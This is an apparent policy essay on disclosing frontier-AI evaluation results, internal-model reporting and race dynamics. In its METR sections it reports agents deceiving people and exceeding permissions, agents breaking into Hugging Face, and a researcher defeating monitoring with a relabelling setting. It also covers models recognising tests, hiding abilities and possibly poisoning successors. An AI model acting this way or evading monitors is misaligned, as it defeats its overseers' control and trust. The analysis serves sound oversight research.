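In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, proposed three tiers for reporting the results of biological safety tests on AI models. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) would make public each test's purpose, general method, main results and limitations. The public would usually also learn which models the developer tested and see one example question without hazardous details such as the name of the virus.

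A trusted network would get the detailed methods and analysis, along with a full account of how an attacker might use the model. This network could include government agencies, vetted researchers, key suppliers and other AI developers. Private test questions, training data and ways to exploit a particular model would go only to people who need them to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security officials.

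In the virus example, the public would see the verdict, both scores and one edited question. Another developer might also see how the test worked, but not the other 199 questions. The tiers don't list the model's answers separately, though any containing usable advice would presumably stay private.

Because rivals can belong to the trusted network, the tiers do more to prevent misuse than to prevent competitive leakage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) instead proposes sharing findings according to each recipient's responsibilities. The assessed company and the body that supervises the evaluators would get everything. A business that uses the model would learn how well it works in that business but would not see the developer's trade secrets. The proposal also includes anonymous summaries of failures that recur across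 many evaluations.

The Forum's experts disagreed most about techniques for improving a model's performance in a test, such as giving it extra tools. Many wanted developers to publish them so that others could repeat the work. Without a consensus, the Forum put these techniques in the trusted tier and suggested that the public might learn only general facts, such as how many hours the testers spent.

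Eight of the 18 kinds of information on the Forum's list can change tier depending on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the evidence is less hazardous and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model does have the ability, the developer might publish only an overall risk level.

This flexibility is sensible, but it can reveal the result. If a developer publishes long reports on its harmless models and then a single line about a new one, readers will guess that the new model is not harmless. Developers could reduce this problem by committing before each test to publish the same minimum amount of detail, whatever the result. They could still send more to the trusted network when a finding was reassuring.

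### Telling defenders first

The Forum's tiers specify who may see a result, but do not make anyone act on it. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a system that would, after interviewing 66 experts. They adapt the way researchers report software flaws to abilities that could cause serious harm but may also have good uses. The process has five steps:

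1. A finder discovers the ability. This could be the developer, a contractor, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a clearing house, ideally a government office.
3. The clearing house picks out the serious reports and sends each one to the agency in charge of that kind of risk.
4. The agency checks the finding and brings in defenders, such as other agencies, AI companies and businesses that sell DNA.
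5. The public hears about it later, after the defenders have had as much time as possible to prepare.

One of their two worked examples closely resembles the water-pump case. Partway through training a model, a developer finds that it can attack critical infrastructure. The clearing house alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which repeats the test and informs the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, then helps agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later another country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

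That ending is optimistic, since the backlog of unfixed flaws in Anthropic's Project Glasswing suggests that a year may not be long enough. Early warning would still help, because agencies could fix the flaws in the most important systems first.

In the other example, academics find that an AI tool can design dangerous viruses that DNA sellers would not recognise, because the sellers check for similarities to known viruses. A government laboratory checks the finding, the sellers work on better screening, and the developer may limit who can use the tool. Other groups might be able to build a similar tool within six to 12 months. Neither example sets a date for telling the public. Leaving the date open avoids publishing before defences are ready, but also lets officials delay indefinitely.

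O'Brien and colleagues want reports to cover all the developer's tests for dangerous abilities, its safety measures, and the amount and location of the computing power used in training, but not the model's design, training data or training methods. Kolt and colleagues would leave out computing power too. That information would help officials estimate who else could train such a model, but if the report leaked, rivals would learn the size of the training run.

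The clearing house would have 15 staff and cost about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is at most 67 reports per employee, which seems manageable if most of them concern real dangers. But many of the experts complained that current definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. A company worried about penalties might report every doubtful case and make the serious ones hard to find.

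Governments have since done more to expand testing than to build a clearing house. In 2024 the US and British governments agreed to develop evaluations together. That August the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. METR is working with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

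Some outside checks are also becoming compulsory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must arrange independent evaluations of their models, and that Illinois will require an annual independent audit of large developers. However, none of this guarantees that a warning reaches a water utility, because even when a government finds something through a testing agreement, someone still has to pass the finding on.

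### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without any human's knowledge or permission.

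According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, METR examined the models' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It also looked at incidents of bad behaviour, including some the companies had reported to it privately.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

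One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and switched off or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. Charnock and colleagues describe one weakness in which changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitors ignored it. But METR thinks monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so current models would find this much harder than a person did.

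### What the evaluators could not ask

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR, where she works, got its information by sending four companies a questionnaire. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that models would act against their developers' wishes. For example, METR could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies replied that theirs did not. METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

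METR's contacts at each company passed the answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received an official response. The companies could redact any private information they had shared. They could not stop METR from publishing its report, according to Charnock and colleagues, but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

Cotra's main complaint is that METR had to know in advance what it was looking for, so it could investigate dangers it had already thought of but had little chance of discovering others. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once METR could talk to more experts, many new considerations came up. Cotra uses this experience to argue for opening up almost all frontier research.

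The companies had good reason to refuse to answer the open-ended question about training, since a detailed answer would be extremely valuable to a rival. But they could have answered it privately and still controlled what METR published. Evaluators have to ask broad questions to find unexpected dangers, but the public mainly needs to know their findings and how far to trust them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

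### Assessors inside the company

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Banks and nuclear power stations have long had resident inspectors, and AI assessors based at a company could likewise examine systems that it would never send outside its offices.

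In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues compared four options for publishing what these assessors find.

| What the assessors publish | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that the assessment took place | No public pressure on the company to fix problems |
| A statement | The company's name, the purpose and the dates | People may assume the company passed |
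| A summary | The main findings, limitations and recommendations | Outsiders cannot check the evidence |
| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and reasoning as well | A greater risk of exposing weaknesses, and longer arguments over redactions |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. A company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The assessors would explain whether the missing material affected their conclusions, and the company would publish a plan for dealing with their recommendations. They also consider an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. This might persuade more companies to take part, but they would be most likely to block the worst findings.

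Current agreements give companies more control than this. OpenAI could redact any unpublished information from the July investigation except an agreed description of its scope and terms. Anthropic had the right to veto the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

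The terms were better for readers in November. Anthropic could again remove unpublished information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the removed information. METR also described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

An outside reader who sees the private version of a report can notice when the public one gives a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version that METR read added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement did not reveal how close the estimate was to two, or how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

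Giving secrets to evaluators also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, then searched its systems for weaknesses in May. They tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Assessors who work on a developer's computers and keep no copies would create less risk than those who receive the same files by email.

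### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence that outside evaluations change what companies do. It examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could count as safety hazards under developers' own safety policies.

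The researchers then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company announced a change, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and publicly connected it to the finding. They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

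Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of serious findings that the study counts as having no response. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The study is better evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted on a finding. Project Zero's public list, by contrast, shows when a company finished each software fix and which deadlines it missed.

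A rule could therefore require developers to publish a response to each serious finding within a fixed time. They could say they had fixed the problem, disputed the result or accepted the risk, without explaining how the fix worked. These responses would leak little about their methods and make it much easier to see whether evaluations have any effect. The study's lead author, Stephen Casper, also helped write the paper on assessors inside companies, so the two papers are not entirely independent arguments for stronger outside checks.

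### How disclosure spoils a test

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a published test question can easily end up in a later model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat. The model may then score higher by reproducing a memorized answer, without having gained the ability the question tests.

Suppose a model can really answer 40 percent of the virus questions, but 50 of the 200 have leaked with their answers. If it remembers all 50, its expected score is:

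(50 × 100% + 150 × 40%) ÷ 200 = 55%

An overseer might think a model had become much more dangerous when it had only memorised part of the test. Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is. For example, a developer could train a model to refuse the published questions, but it would still answer similar ones. Contamination may also help explain why open-weight models look closer to the leading models on public tests than on private ones.

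Models may also learn to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research on o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. As OpenAI trained it to be more capable, the rate at which it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, or hide an ability, as researchers have shown some specially trained models can do.

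Publishing descriptions of tests could make the tests easier for later models to recognise, because the descriptions may end up in their training data. However, o3's awareness of being tested rose during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so leaked questions are unlikely to fully explain it. Evaluators probably also need tests that closely resemble ordinary work.

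Publishing a high score can also reveal a dangerous ability to attackers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that defenders have more time if attackers do not know that an ability exists and cannot use a model that has it. Keeping the model unreleased still prevents attackers from using it, but the score could show thieves which model's weights are worth stealing. If a model is already on sale, attackers can test it themselves, and the Forum thinks naming it is usually acceptable.

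### What the remedies cost

Evaluators usually respond to contamination by keeping questions private. They can publish one edited example, but outsiders still cannot check the rest for mistakes. Testing can also reveal private questions to the developer, because the evaluator often has to send them to a model on the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, and a second group of experts can check them for mistakes under the same secrecy, but both arrangements depend on trust.

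Evaluators could also publish old questions once they have replaced them. Outsiders could then check past scores, and contamination would matter much less because nobody would still be using those questions. But specialists would have to keep writing new ones, and a model might score lower only because the new questions were harder. Running a few models on both sets would help to distinguish harder questions from a less capable model.

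Delaying publication is riskier when the finding is a way to exploit a model. The Forum suggests that developers might share such findings more widely after fixing the weakness or after a set time, such as 12 months. By most of the estimates in the section on DeepSeek, open-weight models would have caught up with the tested model by then, so confirming that the ability exists would leak less. But if the same technique works on those models, publishing it could do more harm than it would have earlier, because nobody can repair the downloaded copies.

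Marking redactions is less risky than disclosing the redacted material. A reader who knows that something is missing can put less weight on the conclusion or ask for more evidence. But an attacker may learn from the mark where to look, especially if it appears beside a description of the company's monitoring. Evaluators could avoid this by listing redactions by general subject and explaining only whether the conclusions depend on them. Companies might also share less with evaluators if they knew readers would learn about every redaction.

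Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and evaluators usually depend on companies for access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that a new industry standard for independent evaluators cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing their findings. He imagines an evaluator softening a report in the hope that the company will hire them or invite them back. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can work for a company they have assessed, but this would not help an organisation that needs the company's permission for its next assessment. A legal right of access for qualified evaluators would address that problem more directly, because a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by denying them further access.

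## Reports on AI that does AI research inside the labs

Frontier developers usually publish safety results when they release a model, but by then the model may have spent weeks or months doing research inside the company. It could have written training code, produced data for its successor or checked other models' work. If the company never releases the model, the public may never see a report on it. Several groups therefore want regular reports on AI that does AI research, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The main objection is that these reports could show each company how close its rivals are and push all of them to take more risks.

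### How far ahead the internal models are

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart of Anthropic's models to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. On average, the internal model was ahead by about 5 points on AECI, the capability index in the chart. Other ways of handling the data, such as allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public Fable model, gave an average gap between 4.5 and 5.4 points. The figures cover only Anthropic. They may also understate the gap, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a smaller team may have had it earlier.

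A delay of a given length matters more when progress is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an 11-week study that drew on internal performance data, staffing records, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. If so, a six-week lead today represents about as much progress as a 12-week lead did at the old pace.

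METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. But its estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators, just below the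 factor of two that Anthropic had publicly denied reaching. Someone outside the company needs to see the data when a measurement is that close to two.

The gap between internal and public models may also grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building safeguards for the public, arranging secure access for cloud partners and training the model to design presentations. A company that expects to win a race to superintelligence has less and less reason to do this work for a few months' sales.

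### What companies choose to publish

Most of what outsiders know about automated AI research comes from "patchy, voluntary releases", as CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls them in its report *When AI Builds AI*. Suppose a developer announces that its agents now complete half of the research tasks it gives them, up from a quarter six months ago. The agents succeed at 80 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 20 percent of those that involve writing new code, and the developer gives them equal numbers of each.

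These numbers would give an overseer evidence that the agents were improving quickly and were already good at monitoring training, where an undetected mistake could affect the next model. Competitors would also learn from them which parts of research to try to automate first, and the developer would have to decide whether that leak was acceptable.

But a success rate can rise even if the models don't improve. If the developer's researchers learned that the agents were good at monitoring and raised it to three-quarters of their tasks, the rate would rise from 50 to 65 percent with no improvement in the agents. An overseer would need to know how the mix of tasks had changed and how much of the finished work a person had checked.

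Companies can also choose their own measures. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published a survey in which staff reported, on average, a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Nobody could compare that figure directly with another company's rate of completed tasks. Surveys are also weak evidence on their own. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's reasons included the small sample and coarse questions of the staff survey behind that conclusion, and the fact that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

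### Quarterly reports and four-day notices

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making such reports compulsory and uniform. Its paper, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, borrows from US securities law, under which public companies file quarterly reports and announce major events in between. Each large developer would file a confidential federal report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research. If it discovered a material change between reports, it would have four business days to file a notice.

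The main metric is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. A regulator could check this against a company's computer logs. Developers would also report the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines, and whether their review meets a fixed test of meaningful oversight. The test asks four things:

- whether people can and do step in before the AI's work enters the wider research process;
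- whether the work arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each piece;
- whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- whether the review process gives people real control over decisions the AI makes on its own.

Estimates that only the company can make, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would be supplementary.

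Overseers can use the review rate to estimate how likely harmful changes are to escape review. If people check a random 2 percent of the changes that agents make to a company's training code, and an agent makes ten harmful ones, the chance that no one reviews any of the ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. The share of computing power is a cruder measure, because an agent could make an important design decision using very little of it.

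California's SB 53 already requires reports on internal use, and New York's RAISE Act will require similar confidential summaries every quarter. The Californian version is much less specific.

| | SB 53 | Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
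| Regular report | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months |
| Notice of a sudden change | None | Within four business days |
| Content | A summary of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Measurements of automated research and human review |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | A federal regulator |

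A developer could satisfy California's requirements with a summary that gave no measurements, but under the plan a federal regulator could compare companies and track each one over time. If a report looked wrong, the regulator could examine the company's records or send in an accredited outside examiner. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but never for a truthful report alone. This should make them less afraid to look for problems than they are under incident reporting, though a report could still lead to closer scrutiny.

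The plan does not define the "material change" that would trigger the four-day notice, and it leaves most details to later regulations. Charnock and colleagues discuss one definition, under which a company would report whenever something invalidates its published argument that internal use is safe. The length of the report would depend on how much the risk had changed. This definition is more precise than "material", but it still relies on the company to notice that its own argument has failed.

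The notice also covers only the automation of research, so the water-pump finding would not trigger it unless the same model had also taken over more of the company's research. For dangerous abilities, the plan would require each developer to state in its safety framework when it would notify federal authorities. The regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also writes that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Checks at release may keep a dangerous model from the public, but they also give its developer another reason to keep using it internally, where those checks do not apply.

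### What to ask about an internal model

The federal plan concentrates on research, while Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. From a longer list, they pick four questions, one for each category, that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden and risk.

| Category | Question for the developer | What an overseer could learn | What the answer could give away |
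|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Whether tests of the public models still say much about the risk | The developer's lead, and the fact that a new ability is possible |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | How far an error or sabotage could spread before anyone noticed | Where the company uses AI in training |
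| Safeguards | What protections apply to internal models? | Whether a model doing sensitive work has any monitoring | In a detailed answer, how to evade the monitoring |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do about them? | Whether the company later keeps its promises | Which behaviours nobody is watching for |

It is worth asking labs about their safeguards even if the public answer is only a sentence long. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A company could disclose that a model has no monitoring without helping anyone evade oversight, though it would be wise to add monitoring before publishing. Details of existing monitoring should go only to a regulator or evaluator.

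Answers about governance usually leak the least. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before letting most of its staff use Mythos Preview. A rival learns almost nothing from this about how to build the model, and outsiders can ask whether a day was long enough. Charnock and colleagues mention a less obvious risk, that a company could point to a competitor's weaker practices to justify its own.

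The capabilities question is the hardest to answer safely in public, because other developers could learn from even one sentence that they are behind. Charnock and colleagues would give some information of this kind to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay.

Without access to the models, however, a regulator may be unable to check any of the four answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because someone could later use their written answers against them. That is optimistic if a company expects nobody to look at its internal systems. The federal plan's power to inspect records would make false answers riskier.

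### A race between two teams

The fear that disclosure will speed up a race has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = capability − safety level

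The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing one. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team that avoids disaster is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which also runs from 0 to 1, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

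Suppose two teams have full enmity. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6. Each knows its own capability, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each team's best strategy is then to set its safety level at half its capability, if the other does the same. A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.3. The team with the higher capability minus safety wins, so A wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and its safety level of 0.4 leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster.

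Now suppose a law makes both teams publish their capabilities. If A stayed at 0.4, B could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.2. B would then have almost a 20 percent chance of a safe victory, which is better than losing. A can see this too, so it cuts its safety level to 0.2, where it wins even if B takes no precautions. This raises the risk of disaster to 80 percent.

When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Disclosure can therefore also make a race safer if it shows that the leader is far ahead. The next table keeps A at 0.8 and changes B.

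| B's capability | A's lead | Risk if each team knows only its own capability | Risk if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 percent | 80 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 60 percent | 40 percent |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In this example, the average risk is 50 percent if neither team knows its own capability and 67 percent once each team does. It stays at 67 percent when they also learn each other's. Companies already test their own models, so a disclosure rule can only add knowledge of other companies' capabilities.

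Disclosure does more harm on average when differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by cutting safety. If capabilities can range from 0 to 2, publishing them raises the average risk from 33 to 42 percent. If they can range from 0 to 4, it raises the risk from 8 to 23 percent. In these races a capable team would usually take full precautions unless it learned that a rival was close behind.

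Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 in the original example also doubles A's safety level with public capabilities, to 0.4, because B minds losing less. Companies that trusted one another to build AI safely would have less to fear from disclosure.

### When the leader might lose

The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) instead let a lead improve a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads have more effect on who wins. They also found that revealing capabilities makes teams compete harder if they learn they are evenly matched, and less if they learn they are far apart.

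A small change to the example shows why it matters that the higher score is certain to win. Suppose instead that teams with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and every 0.1 of lead adds 10 percentage points. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, publishing them raises the risk of disaster from 39 to 49 percent, compared with 60 to 80 percent in the original example. Averaged over all capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk is about 46 percent whether or not they are published. Cutting safety now improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so the team has less reason to do it when it learns that its rival is close.

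Real AI development has so far looked more like this second race. Rivals have repeatedly matched leading models within months, and several companies make money at the same time. The first race might become more realistic if automated research let a small lead grow quickly. The proposed reports are meant to detect that kind of growth.

Defenders of disclosure also reply that secrecy leads rivals to overestimate each other's capabilities. Brinton argues that the lag between internal capabilities and public releases intensifies the race unnecessarily. In both models, teams' guesses about each other are right on average, but a frightened company may guess too high. If A wrongly believes that B's capability is 0.75, it will choose a safety level of only 0.05 and have a 95 percent chance of causing a disaster. Learning that B is really at 0.6 would lower the risk to 80 percent.

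*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A competitor that reads this rumour learns that it may be behind, but not by how much, and might imagine a bigger gap than the real one. Many American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it had very few. Disclosing an accurate figure would calm the competitor only if the real gap was smaller than it feared, or too large to be worth chasing.

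Neither model includes a regulator. Suppose a regulator learns both teams' capabilities and forbids any safety level below 0.5. B can no longer threaten to abandon its precautions, so A can choose 0.7 and still win the original race. The risk of disaster falls to 30 percent, even though both capabilities are public. Real regulators cannot measure safety this precisely, but the example shows that the harm comes from what teams are free to do with the information.

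The race objection therefore applies mainly to public reports and much less to confidential ones like those in the federal plan. The plan would require public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight work, along with combined figures for the industry. When few companies report, even combined figures can reveal an individual company's figure. If only two developers file reports and the published average is 40 percent automated, the one at 30 percent knows the other is at 50. The regulator could avoid this by publishing a broad range or waiting several months.

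### Using only models the public can use

Some critics would rather remove the gap between internal and public models than report on it. On November 24, 2026, Brinton proposed that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. The rule would not require a new index of automation, and everyone could test the models used to build the next generation. Brinton does not think the rule would slow AI development enough by itself, but expects that companies would keep most of their revenue and the United States would keep its lead over China.

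Patel made a similar proposal on December 2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the public to have access to the model for at least 90 days before the company could use it this way. Companies could still take as long as they wanted to prepare a release, and could block the public version from doing advanced AI research so that foreign competitors could not use it for that purpose.

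According to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous as a researcher, because it could poison its successor's training data or weaken the systems that contain it. In this view, a company must do more than make a model safe for the public before trusting it to build another model.

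This argument is persuasive for a model that might act against its developer, but less so for one that follows instructions too readily. A public model has to withstand millions of users, some of whom will keep trying to get instructions for a weapon, while an internal model may have only a few hundred vetted researchers as users. The internal model could be safe enough for their work even if a determined stranger could trick it into designing a virus, and forcing its release would then spread its capabilities for the sake of transparency. The developer of the water-pump model would have to choose between releasing it before the utilities had repaired their software and giving up its help with research, and a company in a close race might be tempted to release it.

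A release would also make the model available for distillation. Open-weight models trail the leaders by only about four to ten months, depending on the test, and a company that had to wait 90 days would lose part of that lead. It could continue its research with older models, so it would not lose the full three months. But foreign companies outside the rule would not have to wait.

The rule would also be hard to write. A company might release a model at a price almost nobody would pay, or offer a version with its best abilities switched off. Under Patel's exception for AI research, outsiders could not test the ability that worries them most. The law would have to specify how similar the public and internal versions must be, and whether a company could use an unfinished model to produce training data or grade another model's work. It might also need an exception for safety research, because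 testing a new model's safeguards could require other models of similar strength. But a company could then describe a lot of ordinary research as safety work.

Finally, the regulator could not enforce the rule without knowing which models a company was using internally, and finding that out would take much the same records and inspections as the quarterly reports. A legislature could start with those reports and use them to measure the gap before deciding whether to force any releases.

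## Publishing nearly all frontier AI research

Quarterly reports and earlier releases would still not tell outsiders exactly how companies train their models. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes scenarios about the future of AI, proposed that frontier developers publish nearly all their research as they do it, including code, experiments and algorithmic secrets. The group calls this total research transparency. Unlike the Bermuda rule, it would reveal work that its owners mean to keep secret.

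### The agreement behind the proposal

The proposal is part of Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) from about 2030 until 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) notes that the scenario's creators recommend the plan but do not predict it. They put the chance of it happening at 3 to 15 percent, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50 percent.

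In the scenario, a US president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, declare their purchases, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Nobody trains new models during the first year, but existing ones keep running. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the planners estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side could audit.

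The plan restarts research in 2030 under four principles: buy time so that progress continues at a more ordinary pace, open up the research, spread AI widely, and prefer progress that governments can reverse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, described the first two in an August 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox. The plan relies on more computing power and discourages new methods, because a government can switch off a large data centre but cannot take back an algorithm its rivals have learned.

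The deal could work without public research, so publication needs a separate justification. To check that the other side is keeping its promises, each government has to see how the other uses its chips, but nobody else needs that information. In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the planners says that total research transparency is not a "load bearing part" of the plan.

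Disclosure would also need someone to act on what it revealed. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a model that keeps learning while it works. Researchers around the world notice at once because the work is public. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two countries' leaders shout and threaten until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, even though each country would be able to destroy much of the other's computing power. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present. But if the leaders had failed to agree, the method would already have been available worldwide.

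### What would be public and what would stay sealed

Plan A separates the data centres that run finished models for customers from those used for training and research. Companies would still own the research centres, but American and Chinese auditors would monitor them. Each research centre would keep three databases.

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Model weights, records of the models' internal calculations, some datasets and some training settings | No human, inside or outside the company |
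| Internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI models write out | People working on the site |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the site | Anyone |

Anyone could request material from the internal database or ask an AI model to search it and write a report. The answer would also go into the public database. Outsiders could buy computing time on the site to run their own experiments on partially trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

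To make the weights harder to steal, each site would send out only about one megabyte a second, and people would bid to use this capacity. The limit cannot protect the weights by itself. At the full rate, one terabyte of weights could be sent out in about 12 days. A thief who secretly used 1 percent of the capacity would need a little over three years.

The limit therefore helps mainly by giving auditors time to notice a theft. The public copy of all outgoing traffic would help them, since 12 days of meaningless data would look suspicious. But a thief might hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking reports. Anyone who knew how to extract the pieces could then get them from the public database.

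At six characters a word, one megabyte a second is about 14 billion words of text a day. That would let nearly every new method leave the site as soon as someone asked for it, as the planners intend, but people could read only a tiny part of what came out.

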